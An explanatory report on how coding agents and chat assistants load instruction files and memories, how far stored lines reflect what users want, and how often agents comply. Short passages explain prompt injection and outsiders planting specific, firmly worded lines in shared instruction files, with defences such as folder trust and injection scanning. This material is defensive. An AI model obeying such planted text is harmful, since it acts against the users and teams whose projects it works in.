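# Project instruction files and assistant memory as evidence of what a user wants

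## What are instruction files and assistant memories, and how do they reach the model?

An instruction file is a text file that a coding agent loads as standing guidance on how to work. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. An assistant memory is a store of facts and preferences that a chat assistant gathers from a user's conversations and uses in later ones. Both exist because a language model begins each conversation with no knowledge of previous ones, and because people leave a lot out of their requests.

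Suppose a developer who maintains an inventory program types "add a warning when stock is low". The request specifies what the program should do but not how. In the programming language Python, the program can issue the warning through `print()`, which writes text to the screen, or through the `logging` module, which attaches a severity to each message and can send it to a file. If the project has an instruction file with the line "Report warnings and status messages with print()", the agent has a reason to choose `print()` and no need to ask. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) uses this line to illustrate what an agent receives.

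A convention is a settled choice like this one, where several options would work. A record is any line stored in a file or a memory that bears on what the user wants. The present request is what the user asks for in the current conversation. The line about `print()` is a record of a convention, and it matters only because the present request didn't specify that choice.

### The kinds of record

A project file is stored in the repository, the shared store of a project's code and history, so everyone who works on the project gets it. A user-level file is stored on one person's machine and applies to all their projects. The line about `print()` belongs in a project file, while a request to have every change explained in plain English belongs in a user-level one.

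The file name with the widest support is AGENTS.md. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, describes a deliberately light format. It uses ordinary Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists) and has no required sections. Suggested contents include build and test commands, code conventions and security considerations. In one of his examples, the Kubo developers use the file to tell agents to build the program with `make build`, because the more obvious command, `go build`, leaves out settings it needs. This instruction is worth storing because a competent programmer could otherwise choose the wrong command.

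Other tools have their own files. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, reads CLAUDE.md, Google's Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md, and GitHub Copilot reads `.github/copilot-instructions.md`. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, keeps separate rule files in the folder `.cursor/rules/`. It also used a file named `.cursorrules`, but has since deprecated it in favour of AGENTS.md.

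Instruction files are recent. Developers began adding `.cursorrules` and Copilot instructions to repositories in 2024, according to *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi et al., 2026). Claude Code came out in February 2025. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, adopted AGENTS.md in May 2025, and a specification intended for all tools followed in August. On 28 August, GitHub announced that its coding agent would read AGENTS.md as well as CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md (*Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions*, 2025). Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md directly until version 2.1.277. As late as June 2026, Anthropic still advised users in its documentation to create a CLAUDE.md that pulled in their AGENTS.md.

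On 2 February 2026, Galster and colleagues scanned 32,564 public repositories on GitHub, a site where developers host code, and found configuration files for coding agents in 2,853, just under 9 percent. Of those, 2,586 had instruction files, while the rest had only other configuration, such as settings. CLAUDE.md appeared in 1,187 repositories, AGENTS.md in 1,021 and Copilot's instructions in 930, and some repositories had more than one. In 301 cases, CLAUDE.md did little more than point to AGENTS.md, a plausible workaround because the tool that reads CLAUDE.md could not yet read AGENTS.md, the common format.

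The 9 percent figure describes established open-source projects, where somebody had to add a file to an existing way of working. Galster and colleagues kept only repositories created before 2024 and still active in the second half of 2025, with at least two contributors and a substantial history. Projects begun with agents in mind and private company code may look quite different. The presence of a file also doesn't prove that anyone uses it, although 72 percent of the repositories with such files also contained changes visibly made by an AI tool, which the researchers treat as a lower bound. A scan of repositories can find only project files, because user-level files stay on people's own machines and memories stay with the companies that run the assistants.

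In a chat assistant, the closest equivalent to an instruction file is the custom instruction, which the user writes in the settings to tell the assistant what it should know and how it should respond. A saved memory is a single stored item, such as the fact that the user is vegetarian. Some assistants save a memory only when the user asks, while others also save one when the model judges it useful. An assistant can also draw on past chats without saving individual items. The system searches old conversations, or keeps a running summary of them, and gives the model what seems relevant.

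Auto memory is a set of notes that a coding agent writes for itself about a project and reloads in later sessions. These notes come about in a similar way to a chat assistant's memory. If the developer in the example tells the agent "we use logging here", the agent may save that correction as a note, and nobody has to edit an instruction file.

### How Claude Code loads its files

The harness, the software around a model that assembles its input and runs its tools, finds the instruction files and places their text in the context window, which is the text the model can use when it produces its next output. Claude Code is a good example because Anthropic documents its procedure in detail. The table lists the levels of instruction file described in Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, in the order they load.

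| Level | Where the file lives | Typical contents | Who works under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed | A system folder, such as `/etc/claude-code/CLAUDE.md` on Linux | Company coding standards, security and compliance rules | Everyone in the organisation |
| User | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` | Personal style, preferred tools | One person, in every project |
| Project | `CLAUDE.md` or `.claude/CLAUDE.md` in the repository | Architecture, build commands, team conventions | Everyone who shares the repository |
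| Local | `CLAUDE.local.md` in the repository folder, kept out of the shared history | Private notes, such as preferred test data | One person, in one project |

If the developer starts a session in the folder `warehouse/stock/`, Claude Code loads the managed file first and the user's own file next. It then loads every CLAUDE.md and CLAUDE.local.md in that folder and in each folder above it. The most specific guidance comes last, because Claude Code orders these files from the top of the file system down and puts each local file after the shared file in the same folder. The text of `warehouse/CLAUDE.md` therefore comes before that of `warehouse/stock/CLAUDE.md`.

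Anthropic says that Claude Code joins these files end to end, so a later file does not replace an earlier one. If the user-level file contains an instruction to use `logging` and the project file contains one to use `print()`, the model receives both, and Anthropic warns that the model may follow either.

An instruction file can import other files by naming their paths after an @ sign. Before the text reaches the model, Claude Code replaces each import with the contents of the imported file, through as many as four levels, and removes comments that maintainers have left for one another. If a file instead has a sentence telling the model to read another file, the model gets that file's text only if it opens the file. The 301 pointer files that Galster and colleagues counted included both kinds, so two repositories that looked alike to their maintainers could give the model different amounts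 of information.

Claude Code loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md only when the agent reads, writes or edits another file in that subfolder. Path-scoped rules work similarly. They are short files in `.claude/rules/` whose header lists patterns of file names, and each one loads when the agent works on a matching file. This saves space, but an instruction may load too late or never. If the line about `print()` is in `warehouse/alerts/CLAUDE.md` and the developer starts the session in `warehouse/`, the model doesn't have that line while it plans the change. If the agent then puts the low-stock warning in a new file elsewhere and never touches the `alerts` folder, the line never loads.

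The size limit depends on when a file loads. Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md in full at launch if it is no larger than 4 MiB, though Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines because the model follows longer ones less closely. Files that load on demand have a lower limit, which is 40,000 characters for a model with a context window of 200,000 tokens (word fragments). If a file is longer than that, the model gets the beginning and a note to read the rest.

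By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the starting folder or any folder above it. The user's own `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` does not count, so personal preferences stored there load alongside a shared AGENTS.md. But if a developer adds a CLAUDE.local.md for a few private notes in a project that relies on AGENTS.md, her agent stops reading the team's conventions unless she changes a setting, while her colleagues' agents still read them.

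Claude Code's auto memory gives each repository a folder containing an index, MEMORY.md, and separate files for individual topics. At the start of every conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of the index, whichever comes first. The rest of the index stays on disk but doesn't enter the context window, and a topic file enters only when the model opens it. If the agent writes an index that exceeds the limit, the harness returns an error with an instruction to shorten the file.

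According to Anthropic, these notes record the user's role and working preferences, corrections the user has given and approaches the user has confirmed, decisions and deadlines that can't be found in the code, and places to look for information outside the project. The agent is supposed to skip whatever it could work out from the code and whatever CLAUDE.md already covers. When a user tells Claude Code to remember something, it goes into auto memory by default. Anthropic's example is "always use pnpm, not npm", which are two programs for installing JavaScript packages. Auto memory stays on one machine, so a convention the whole team should share can end up as a private note unless the user asks for it to go into CLAUDE.md.

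When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, Claude Code can compact it by condensing the earlier content. It then rereads the CLAUDE.md at the project's root from disk and restores it in full. Instruction files from subfolders and path-scoped rules return when the agent next touches a matching file. An instruction that the user gave only in conversation isn't reloaded and may be lost, so storing a convention in a file helps even within a single session.

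Codex works similarly, with a few differences. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it reads one file from the user's Codex folder, then at most one from each folder on the path from the project root to the folder where the session started. It also joins the files end to end, and OpenAI says the files nearer the starting folder override earlier ones because they appear later in the text. One file actually replaces another only within a folder, where Codex reads AGENTS.override.md instead of the AGENTS.md beside it. Codex stops at the starting folder, and OpenAI doesn't describe it loading files from deeper folders as it works, as Claude Code does.

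Codex also limits the combined size of the files, to 32 KiB unless the user raises it, and stops adding files when it reaches that limit. It starts with the most general file, so the most specific guidance is the most likely to be left out. If a team has a very long file at the root of its repository, Codex could leave out the line about warnings in the `stock` folder.

### How chat assistants store and retrieve memories

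A chat assistant that has talked with someone for two years cannot fit every past conversation into each new one. Its memory system has to extract information from the old conversations, store it, and retrieve what is relevant to the current request. The three large consumer assistants all do this, and their methods have changed more than once.

OpenAI launched memory in ChatGPT in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the model wrote to that list only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user saying "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that builds memories from the chat history without being asked. For a year this process supplemented the saved list. ChatGPT's memory now relies on a more capable version, which Thurrott dates to 4 June 2026. This version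 revises entries as time passes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one.

Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can currently draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected applications such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant looks for relevant context only when that is likely to improve the answer, not for every response. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, and a list of sources may appear under a reply. OpenAI cautions that the summary is incomplete and that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response. Where available, users can also switch back to the older list of separate items.

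Claude stores its memory as individual topics and saves to them during the conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives the example of a user who mentions once that a deadline has moved, and the next conversation has the new date. An earlier design, which a few organisations still use, wrote one summary of the whole chat history and refreshed it every 24 hours. Each project in Claude has its own memory, which Claude uses alongside the user's general memory but keeps separate from other projects' memories. By default, Claude does not store sensitive matters such as health, religion or politics, and it never stores some things, such as government ID numbers, even on request.

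Searching past chats is a separate feature for paying users. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant passages and adds them to the model's context. The searches appear in the conversation as tool calls. In September 2025, the software developer Simon Willison asked Claude to list its tools and found two for this purpose, one that searches earlier conversations by content and one that fetches the most recent ones. Anthropic has also offered a memory tool to programmers who build their own agents. Claude uses it to read and write files in a memory folder, again through tool calls, and checks the folder before starting a task.

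Google's Gemini combines the same elements. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that users can save a preference in the settings or by asking Gemini to remember it during a chat. Gemini began referring to past chats for paying subscribers in 2025, and 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that Google was extending the feature to free users everywhere except Europe. Google says that, for each prompt, Gemini determines whether custom instructions, past chats or information from connected Google services could help with the answer. Google has been gradually releasing a setting that lets users turn all of this off for a single chat.

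All these systems filter a conversation twice, first when they save parts of it and again when they retrieve the saved parts relevant to the current request. An instruction file that loads at launch isn't filtered, so the model receives all of it, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

A missing preference therefore means different things in an instruction file and in assistant memory. If a CLAUDE.md file loaded in full and doesn't mention warnings, whoever maintains it wrote nothing about them. If an assistant's answer doesn't reflect a preference, the user may never have expressed it, the system may have failed to save it, or the system may have saved it but not used it this time. Instruction files are also easier to check, because a Claude Code command lists the ones that loaded at the start of the session. ChatGPT users can check the summary and the source list, which have gaps that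 OpenAI acknowledges.

### Where each record arrives

The input to a model is one long text, and the harness labels each part by its source. The product's maker writes the system prompt, which comes first. User messages contain what the user types and anything the harness inserts in the user's place. Tool output is the text returned by the model's actions, such as the contents of a file it opened or a web page it fetched.

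Instruction files reach the model as user messages. Claude Code puts their contents directly after the system prompt, before the actual request. Xu and Wu quote its introduction, which begins "Codebase and user instructions are shown below", asks the model to adhere to them, and then adds, "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written." Codex introduces the files less forcefully, with the heading "AGENTS.md instructions for" followed by the project's path, and wraps the text in a tag labelled INSTRUCTIONS. Both tools put the user-level file and the project file in the same message, with the user-level file first.

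The inventory program's code enters the context window only after the session starts, when the model opens a file such as `inventory.py` and a tool returns its contents. That code may be full of calls to the `logging` module, which would be good evidence of how the project reports things. The model still receives it as tool output, whereas it receives the line about `print()` as a request from the user.

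According to Xu and Wu's summary of work on the instruction hierarchy, developers train models to follow system and user messages ahead of text that tools return. They add that the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave, gives tool output no authority of its own, and that a training dataset released in 2026 reinforces the same order. This training is meant to protect against prompt injection, an attack in which somebody plants a command in a web page or file in the hope that an agent will obey it.

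Although tool output ranks below instructions, agents do act on it when no instruction covers the point, for instance by carrying out the steps that an error message suggests. In a project without an instruction file, an agent that opens `inventory.py` and finds `logging` throughout could reasonably use `logging` too. If a line in the instruction file does cover the point, it outranks the tool output, even if the line is no longer true.

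It doesn't reflect who wrote the line, either. A project file reaches the model in a user message even if a colleague wrote it two years ago or it came from a stranger's repository that the user has just downloaded. Claude Code has at least one safeguard, which is to ask for approval before a project's file imports text from outside the folder in which the user is working. Anthropic explains the dialog as protection against files that other people commit to a shared project. Imports in the user's own file normally load without this approval.

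Memories vary more in where they appear in the model's input. What Claude finds by searching past chats comes back through a tool, and so does an auto memory topic file that a coding agent opens partway through a task. OpenAI and Anthropic don't specify in their help pages which part of the input carries ChatGPT's memories or the topics that Claude saves. The difference could matter, because a developer's preference for `logging` would reach the model as an instruction if it came from a user-level file, but as information if it came from a search of old conversations, even if the wording were identical. Under the trained ranking, the instruction should carry more weight. AGENTS.md should likewise carry less weight if a project has a written instruction for Claude to read it instead of an import, because Claude then opens the file with a tool.

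Even at the higher rank, an instruction file is only guidance. Anthropic describes both CLAUDE.md and auto memory as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially with vague or conflicting instructions. A team that needs certainty has to enforce the rule outside the model. In Claude Code, it can do this with a hook, which is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before every tool use, or with a permission setting that blocks an action outright. Kearns gives similar advice for AGENTS.md, recommending that formatting rules go in the code formatter's configuration and that an automatic check catch forbidden dependencies between parts of a project.

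The model can also depart from the managed file at the top of the hierarchy. Employees cannot exclude that file individually, but it does not load in a session started with all CLAUDE.md loading turned off. Anthropic assigns code style and reminders about handling data to the managed file. It assigns blocking commands and restricting access to files to managed settings, which the software applies whatever the model decides.

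## How good is a stored line as evidence of what the user wants?

The model receives the line about `print()` as a request from the user, no matter who wrote it or how long ago. But how strongly the line suggests that this user wants `print()` depends on what kind of line it is and how it got into the file.

A line is good evidence of a wish if it would probably be in the file when the user has that wish and probably wouldn't be there otherwise. Sensible advice can fail this test. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2025) quote the line "Maintain module separation of concerns" from a Cursor rule file as the kind of practice any experienced developer already knows. Teams that want different things could all write that line, so an agent learns almost nothing from it about what this team wants.

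Rules about crediting AI tools are more informative, because projects disagree. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) counted 1,739 instruction files with rules on commit messages, the notes developers attach to each saved set of changes. Of these, 7.4 percent forbid crediting the AI tool and 3.5 percent require it. An agent couldn't work out a project's preference from general good practice, so a line stating it is useful.

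### What developers write down

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest hand-coded study of these files. The researchers started from a dataset of repositories to which coding agents had contributed and kept the 8,370 with at least five GitHub stars. They searched the root folders for CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and Copilot's instructions, and found 2,303 files in 1,925 repositories. Two people then independently marked which of 16 categories each file in a sample of 332 contained. They agreed on about 80 percent of the labels, and a third person resolved the rest.

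| Category | What it covers | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How to run and write automated tests | 75.9% |
| Implementation details | How to write the code, including style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | Main components and structure | 68.1% |
| Development process | Workflow, including version control | 65.1% |
| Build and run | Commands to compile and start the program | 63.0% |
| System overview | What the project is and does | 59.0% |
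| Maintenance | Keeping code readable, finding and fixing bugs | 44.6% |
| Configuration and environment | Setting up a machine to work on the project | 38.9% |
| Documentation and references | Further documents, and how to document code | 26.8% |
| Debugging | Handling errors and tracing their causes | 25.3% |
| AI integration | The agent's role and behaviour | 24.1% |
| DevOps | Deployment, release and operations | 18.4% |
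| Security | Vulnerabilities and safe practice | 14.8% |
| Performance | Speed and use of resources | 14.5% |
| UI/UX | The user interface | 8.7% |
| Project management | Planning and organisation | 5.4% |

These are mostly things a new colleague would need in the first week. The figures show only how many files mention a topic, so a file with one line about code style counts the same as one with three pages on it. They don't show how much of a file could settle a choice like whether to use `print()` or `logging`.

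Jiang and Nam come closer to that, because they classified individual lines. They worked out the categories by hand on the rule files of 30 repositories, then used a language model to label the files of all 401. Descriptions of the project made up 35 percent of the lines, and general guidelines made up another 33 percent. Conventions particular to a project or its programming language, such as the line about `print()`, accounted for only 15 percent, although 84 percent of the repositories had at least one. Most lines in such a file therefore don't determine which of two workable options an agent should choose.

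Few of the files in the table cover security or performance. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues caution that developers may handle both in other ways, such as code review or automatic scanners, so a file with no line on security is poor evidence that its team doesn't care about it. The gap may also be smaller in other projects. In October 2026, Zarzycki had a model apply the same 16 categories to files from popular, active repositories. After correcting for the model's tendency to over-label, he estimated that 28 percent of files covered security and 15 percent covered performance. The two samples differ in date and in how they were selected, so the higher figure for security doesn't necessarily mean that habits have changed.

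Zarzycki used language models to split the files into 341,852 statements, and estimated that 74 percent of the directives give no reason and that only about one repository in nine ever cites an incident or other evidence. A line without a reason is harder to judge later. If the line about `print()` ended with "because the shop's tills show only printed output", an agent could check whether the tills still work that way.

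Developers seldom record that something has changed. Jiang and Nam found notes about changes in 17 percent of repositories, and these notes made up only about 1 percent of all lines. In one example, a developer tells the agent that the project no longer needs two named packages. Such a note is unusually good evidence because whoever wrote it knew about both the old practice and the new one.

An agent can't rely on a standard layout to find any of this. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) looked at the section headings in a sample of 155 AGENTS.md files and found that content and presentation varied widely.

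### Rules, descriptions and preferences

"Run the tests before committing" is a rule for the agent. "Use print for messages" is an instruction that also describes the project, because a developer would normally write it where messages already go through `print()`. "Explain every change in plain English" is a personal preference. All three are phrased as commands, so a model reading them in one file can't easily tell them apart by their wording.

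Only the description can be checked against the code. The agent can search the inventory program for calls to `print()` and `logging`. If it finds only `logging`, either the line is stale or the team hasn't yet changed the code to match it.

A rule for the agent can't be checked this way. If the last ten commits all broke the tests, somebody has evidently been ignoring the rule, but that may make the team want agents to follow it even more. The agent can at most check a factual part of the rule, such as whether the test command exists. One of the edits that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected corrects `pnpm setup` to `pnpm run setup`, a mistake that anyone could have caught by running the command. But running it couldn't show whether the team wanted the agent to run it first.

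Personal preferences leave even less trace in a repository. The agent could read all of `inventory.py` without learning whether the developer likes long explanations. Evidence of a preference has to come from the person, through what they write now, what they wrote before or how they reacted to earlier work.

Nobody has counted how many lines fall into each of these groups. Zarzycki gives the nearest estimate: on average, a repository's statements are 52.6 percent rules, 29.8 percent descriptions and 17.6 percent references, meaning commands and pointers to other material. But his scheme would tend to count a description worded as a command as a rule, so the 29.8 percent is not the share of lines that an agent could check. He also found that 88.7 percent of repositories have at least one rule governing the code itself, and many of the checkable lines are probably among those rules.

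Even a careful reader can struggle to tell descriptions, rules and references apart. Zarzycki labelled 60 statements before looking at the models' answers. Leaving references aside, he agreed with the models on whether a statement was a description or a rule in 82 to 83 percent of cases, but the agreement was weak when references were included. He had read lists of commands with comments as rules, and explains that one line in these files often describes, refers and instructs at once. So an agent shouldn't have to put each line in a single group. It can treat "use print for messages" as an instruction and still check the claim about the project that comes with it.

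One developer's preferences can also appear in files that a whole team shares. Jiang and Nam quote "Respond in Chinese" from one project's rules and "Do not run test-teardown even if tests are successful" from another's, where the writer explains that they will do this by hand. A colleague who starts a session in the same repository gets that instruction as if it were their own, and may never clean up after the tests because they don't know the agent is leaving it to them.

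### Who wrote the line

A stored line is the strongest evidence of what the user wants when the user typed it themselves. Anthropic recommends adding a line to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when the user types a correction that they also typed last session. A line added for either reason exists because the agent's usual choice was wrong for this user, and they cared enough to write it down.

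A line written by a teammate is weaker evidence of what this user personally likes, but it may be just as good a guide to what they want from the task. If the developer hopes to get the low-stock warning accepted into the shared program, she has a reason to follow the team's convention even if she would prefer something else. It is less certain whether the line represents the team. Jiang and Nam found an average of only 1.72 contributors to the Cursor rules in repositories that kept them in the recommended folder. Others may have read and approved the text, but often one or two people have described the whole team's habits.

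Some lines come from a generator. Coding agents usually offer a command called `/init`. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that this command uses an internal prompt to have the agent inspect the repository and produce a first set of guidelines. Zarzycki found the signature of such a command in 15.8 percent of instruction sets (his term for a repository's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md together). That figure mainly reflects Claude Code's generator, which leaves a recognisable opening sentence, while other tools may leave no trace. In about another 1.6 percent, a framework or tool had inserted its own block. For example, the development server of Next.js, a website framework, adds a block warning the model that the Next.js programming interface may differ from what the model learned in training.

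If `/init` finds `print()` throughout the project and writes "Report warnings with print()", the line adds nothing to the code as evidence of what the team wants. It is a summary of the code on the day the command ran. An agent that notices the line and the code agreeing, and becomes more confident because it has two sources, has counted one source twice. A developer who later reads the line and decides to keep it does add something. According to Zarzycki, 82.4 percent of the instruction sets with a generator's signature received later edits, about the same as the rest, but an edit to the file doesn't show that anyone considered this particular line. (Whether generated files help agents finish their tasks is a different question.)

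Other lines are copies. Jiang and Nam found that 28.7 percent of the lines in their dataset were exact duplicates, some from the documentation of software the project used and some from public collections of ready-made rules. Excluding repositories that had copied everything, the average was 16.3 percent. Zarzycki looked for whole paragraphs that appeared word for word in the files of at least three different owners, and found them in only 3.4 percent of instruction sets. These figures don't conflict, because they measure different things and short lines are much more likely than whole paragraphs to be duplicated, sometimes by coincidence. Someone who pastes in a template has chosen it as a whole, but may not want every line in it.

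The assistant usually writes the entries in its memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports that users had requested only 84 (4.1 percent) of the 2,050 entries ChatGPT had saved about 65 people. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) gives a similar share, 4.64 percent of 7,051 memory updates. Both figures describe who started the saving, not who supplied the content. If a user mentions that she is vegetarian and the assistant saves the fact unasked, the memory is still her own statement. The evidence is weaker when the assistant has generalised. For example, a user in a hurry asks for a two-line answer, and the assistant stores "prefers short answers". She might well have made that request even if she normally likes detail, so it is weak evidence of a general preference.

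### How specific, how broad, how old

Anthropic recommends instructions "concrete enough to verify", such as "Use 2-space indentation" rather than "Format code properly", because models follow specific instructions more reliably. Specific lines are also better evidence of what the user wants. Almost any code could count as properly formatted, so "Format code properly" rules out almost nothing. Zarzycki estimates that only 3.5 percent of directives are completely vague, though 40.5 percent of repositories contain at least one.

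A specific line covers fewer cases than a general one. "Report warnings and status messages with print()" doesn't settle what to do with a trace that only programmers will read, and an agent that applies the line there is guessing. Some developers avoid this problem by referring the agent back to the code. In 38 percent of the repositories Jiang and Nam studied, the rules include something like "Follow existing patterns from similar components." Such a rule can't become stale the way the `print()` line can, but it doesn't help when a project's existing patterns conflict.

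The user may have intended a line to apply more narrowly than its location suggests. A developer who builds web services could write "use logging" in her user-level file without thinking of her small weekend scripts, and the harness would load the line for those too. Within projects, 8.6 percent of repositories have a directive that names a particular agent, and 8.3 percent have one meant for human contributors, but other agents may read these directives too. Memories easily lose their scope because the original conversation isn't attached to them. For example, the memory "Avoid technical terms" may have come from a request about one letter to a customer.

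An older line is weaker evidence mainly because the project or the person has had more time to change. The date of the file's last edit is a poor guide to a line's age. In a random sample of 100 later edits, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 66 added instructions and only 19 removed any, and the typical edit deleted fewer than 15 words. A file edited yesterday can therefore still contain many lines from its first week. A tool that generates the file can also hide a line's age. Anthropic says that `/init` reads an existing AGENTS.md and the rule files of several other tools, and works the relevant parts into the new CLAUDE.md. A three-year-old convention from `.cursorrules` would then look new in the project's history.

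It also matters whether the user has ever seen the line. If she read it last month and left it alone, that is weak confirmation, because people skim. If she has never opened the file or the list of memories, her not objecting is no evidence that she agrees. Jiang and Nam found a rule file that still contained the sentence "Okay, I can help you summarize this pattern for creating a new Cursor rule". A model had evidently written it in reply to somebody, who saved the reply along with the rule. Probably nobody read that file closely before committing it.

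### A line planted by an outsider

An outsider can also plant a line, for instance by proposing a change to an open project or publishing a template with an extra instruction in it. Such a line is no evidence of what the user wants, because the attacker would have put it there whatever the user wanted. The attacker can still make it look like excellent evidence by making it specific, recent and firmly worded, so an agent shouldn't let these qualities make up for an unknown origin.

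*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code comparison of eleven coding agents, describes two precautions. Gemini CLI loads its instruction files only if the user trusts the folder. Hermes scans each file for text typical of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds any. Trusting a folder addresses the relevant question of where a line came from, but the user has to decide for all the files at once. A scan would probably miss a planted line that reads like an ordinary convention, such as an instruction to use a particular package.

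### A worked example with assumed numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how these considerations combine. The numbers below are all assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic clear.

The inventory project's file contains "Report warnings and status messages with print()". Before looking at the code, the agent puts the chance that this convention still holds at 0.8. It then searches the project and finds that every message goes through `logging`. If the convention holds, code like this would be very surprising, with a probability of, say, 0.05. If the team has dropped the convention, it is what one would expect, with a probability of 0.9. The chance that the convention holds, given this code, is then

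(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.22 ≈ 0.18

Consider a hypothetical set of 100 projects with such a line. In 80 of them the team still wants `print()`, though 4 of those 80 have code that uses only `logging`. The other 20 have dropped the convention, and 18 of those have code that uses only `logging`. An agent that finds only `logging` in the code is therefore in one of 22 projects, and the team still wants `print()` in only 4 of them.

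The result depends on the assumptions, and the marks of a good or bad record are reasons for changing them.

| Situation | Chance the convention holds, before looking | Chance of such code if it holds | Chance of such code if dropped | Chance the convention holds, after looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| An old line by an unknown author | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
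| A line the user recently confirmed | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| A line that `/init` wrote from the code | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| The agent has read only one file | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| The team may be in the middle of a change | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| A new convention, with the code still to follow | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.93 |

When the code uniformly contradicts a stored line, even a recently confirmed line is only about as good evidence of what the user wants as the code is. A line generated by `/init` is the weakest evidence in this case, because `/init` describes what it finds. If the code once matched the line and no longer does, the team has probably changed its practice.

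The agent can't conclude much from one file, since a single module may be an exception. A second file full of `logging` would lower the estimate from 0.47 to about 0.16, but only if the two files were independent evidence. If the same person wrote both in the same week, the second adds very little. If the code mixes `print()` and `logging`, and such a mix is as likely with the convention in force as without it, the estimate stays at 0.8.

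In the last two rows of the table, a team writes down a new convention before it migrates the existing code (rewrites it to match). The convention is valid, and the code contradicts it because the decision is recent. With the other numbers as in the first row, the line is still more likely to be right than the code if the chance of finding contradictory code under a valid convention is above 0.225. It is therefore enough for an agent to think a migration is reasonably likely, even if it isn't sure.

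In a similar real case, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined a repository whose maintainers added a rule that code should use four-space indentation, and measured how often AI-written changes had followed it beforehand. Of the 342 lines to which the rule would have applied, 208 (about 61 percent) broke it. In a second repository the figure was 20 percent. On the day the rule appeared in the first repository, an agent that compared it with recent AI-written code would have found mostly violations, but would have been wrong to conclude that the rule was out of date. These are only two repositories, which the researchers picked because the date of the rule was clear, and some of the code in each already followed the rule.

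A coding agent can often tell a new convention from an abandoned one by comparing when the instruction and the code last changed, which a project's version history normally records. If the line about `print()` dates from last month and the `logging` calls are two years old, the team has probably just adopted the convention. If the line is older than the calls, the team has probably abandoned it. A preference in a user-level file or a chat assistant's memory usually has no version history and no code to compare it with, so the agent has only its starting estimate until the user says or does something relevant.

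## Do coding agents follow instruction files, and does it help?

An agent that loads the line about `print()` may still ignore it. It may also follow the line exactly and still write a warning that never appears, because it compared the stock level with the wrong number. So whether agents obey instruction files is a separate question from whether obeying them helps agents complete more tasks. Researchers have measured both and found that agents follow these files more often than not, but that the files have made little measurable difference to how many tasks agents complete.

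### How often agents obey

A clear test of whether agents follow instruction files needs an instruction they would never carry out by chance. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) used a CLAUDE.md that told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. The experiment covered 1,650 sessions on two web projects, and a program checked 16,050 functions for the comment.

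Without the file, the one-line comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions. With the file, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in most of the sessions, added the comment to 60 to 68 percent of functions, depending on how McMillan had arranged the instructions. The file clearly caused the agent to add the comment, but not reliably.

McMillan found no detectable effect on compliance from varying the length of the file, the position of the instruction or the number of files, or from adding a second file that contradicted the first in some sessions. Compliance was 60.0 percent with a 25-line file and 64.0 percent with a 500-line file, so the experiment does not support Anthropic's advice to stay under 200 lines, at least for an instruction this simple. The evidence that length and contradiction make no difference is fairly strong, but for position and number of files, the experiment could rule out only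 effects larger than about 6 percentage points.

The task affected compliance much more. The agent complied in 84.4 percent of functions when it built a button, 71.3 percent when it built an analytics page and only 45.1 percent when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The sidebar was the only task that consisted mainly of changing existing code. Perhaps the agent imitated surrounding functions that lacked the comment, but a single task can't establish that.

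Compliance also fell as a session went on. With each further function, the odds that the agent would include the comment fell by an average of 5.6 percent. At that rate, a 67 percent chance would drop to about 53 percent after ten more functions. The actual decline was less regular. It was steep for the analytics page, but there was no overall decline for a task to add a login system. McMillan noticed the decline only during the analysis, so it needs an independent test. If it holds, a developer who checks only the first function an agent writes will overestimate how well it follows the file.

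Newer models may do better. Claude Opus 4.7 included the comment in about 82 percent of the functions it wrote. However, it ran on a later version of Claude Code with different default settings, and in a quarter of its sessions it asked a question instead of writing code. None of the sessions included a user request for something the file ruled out, which would be a harder test.

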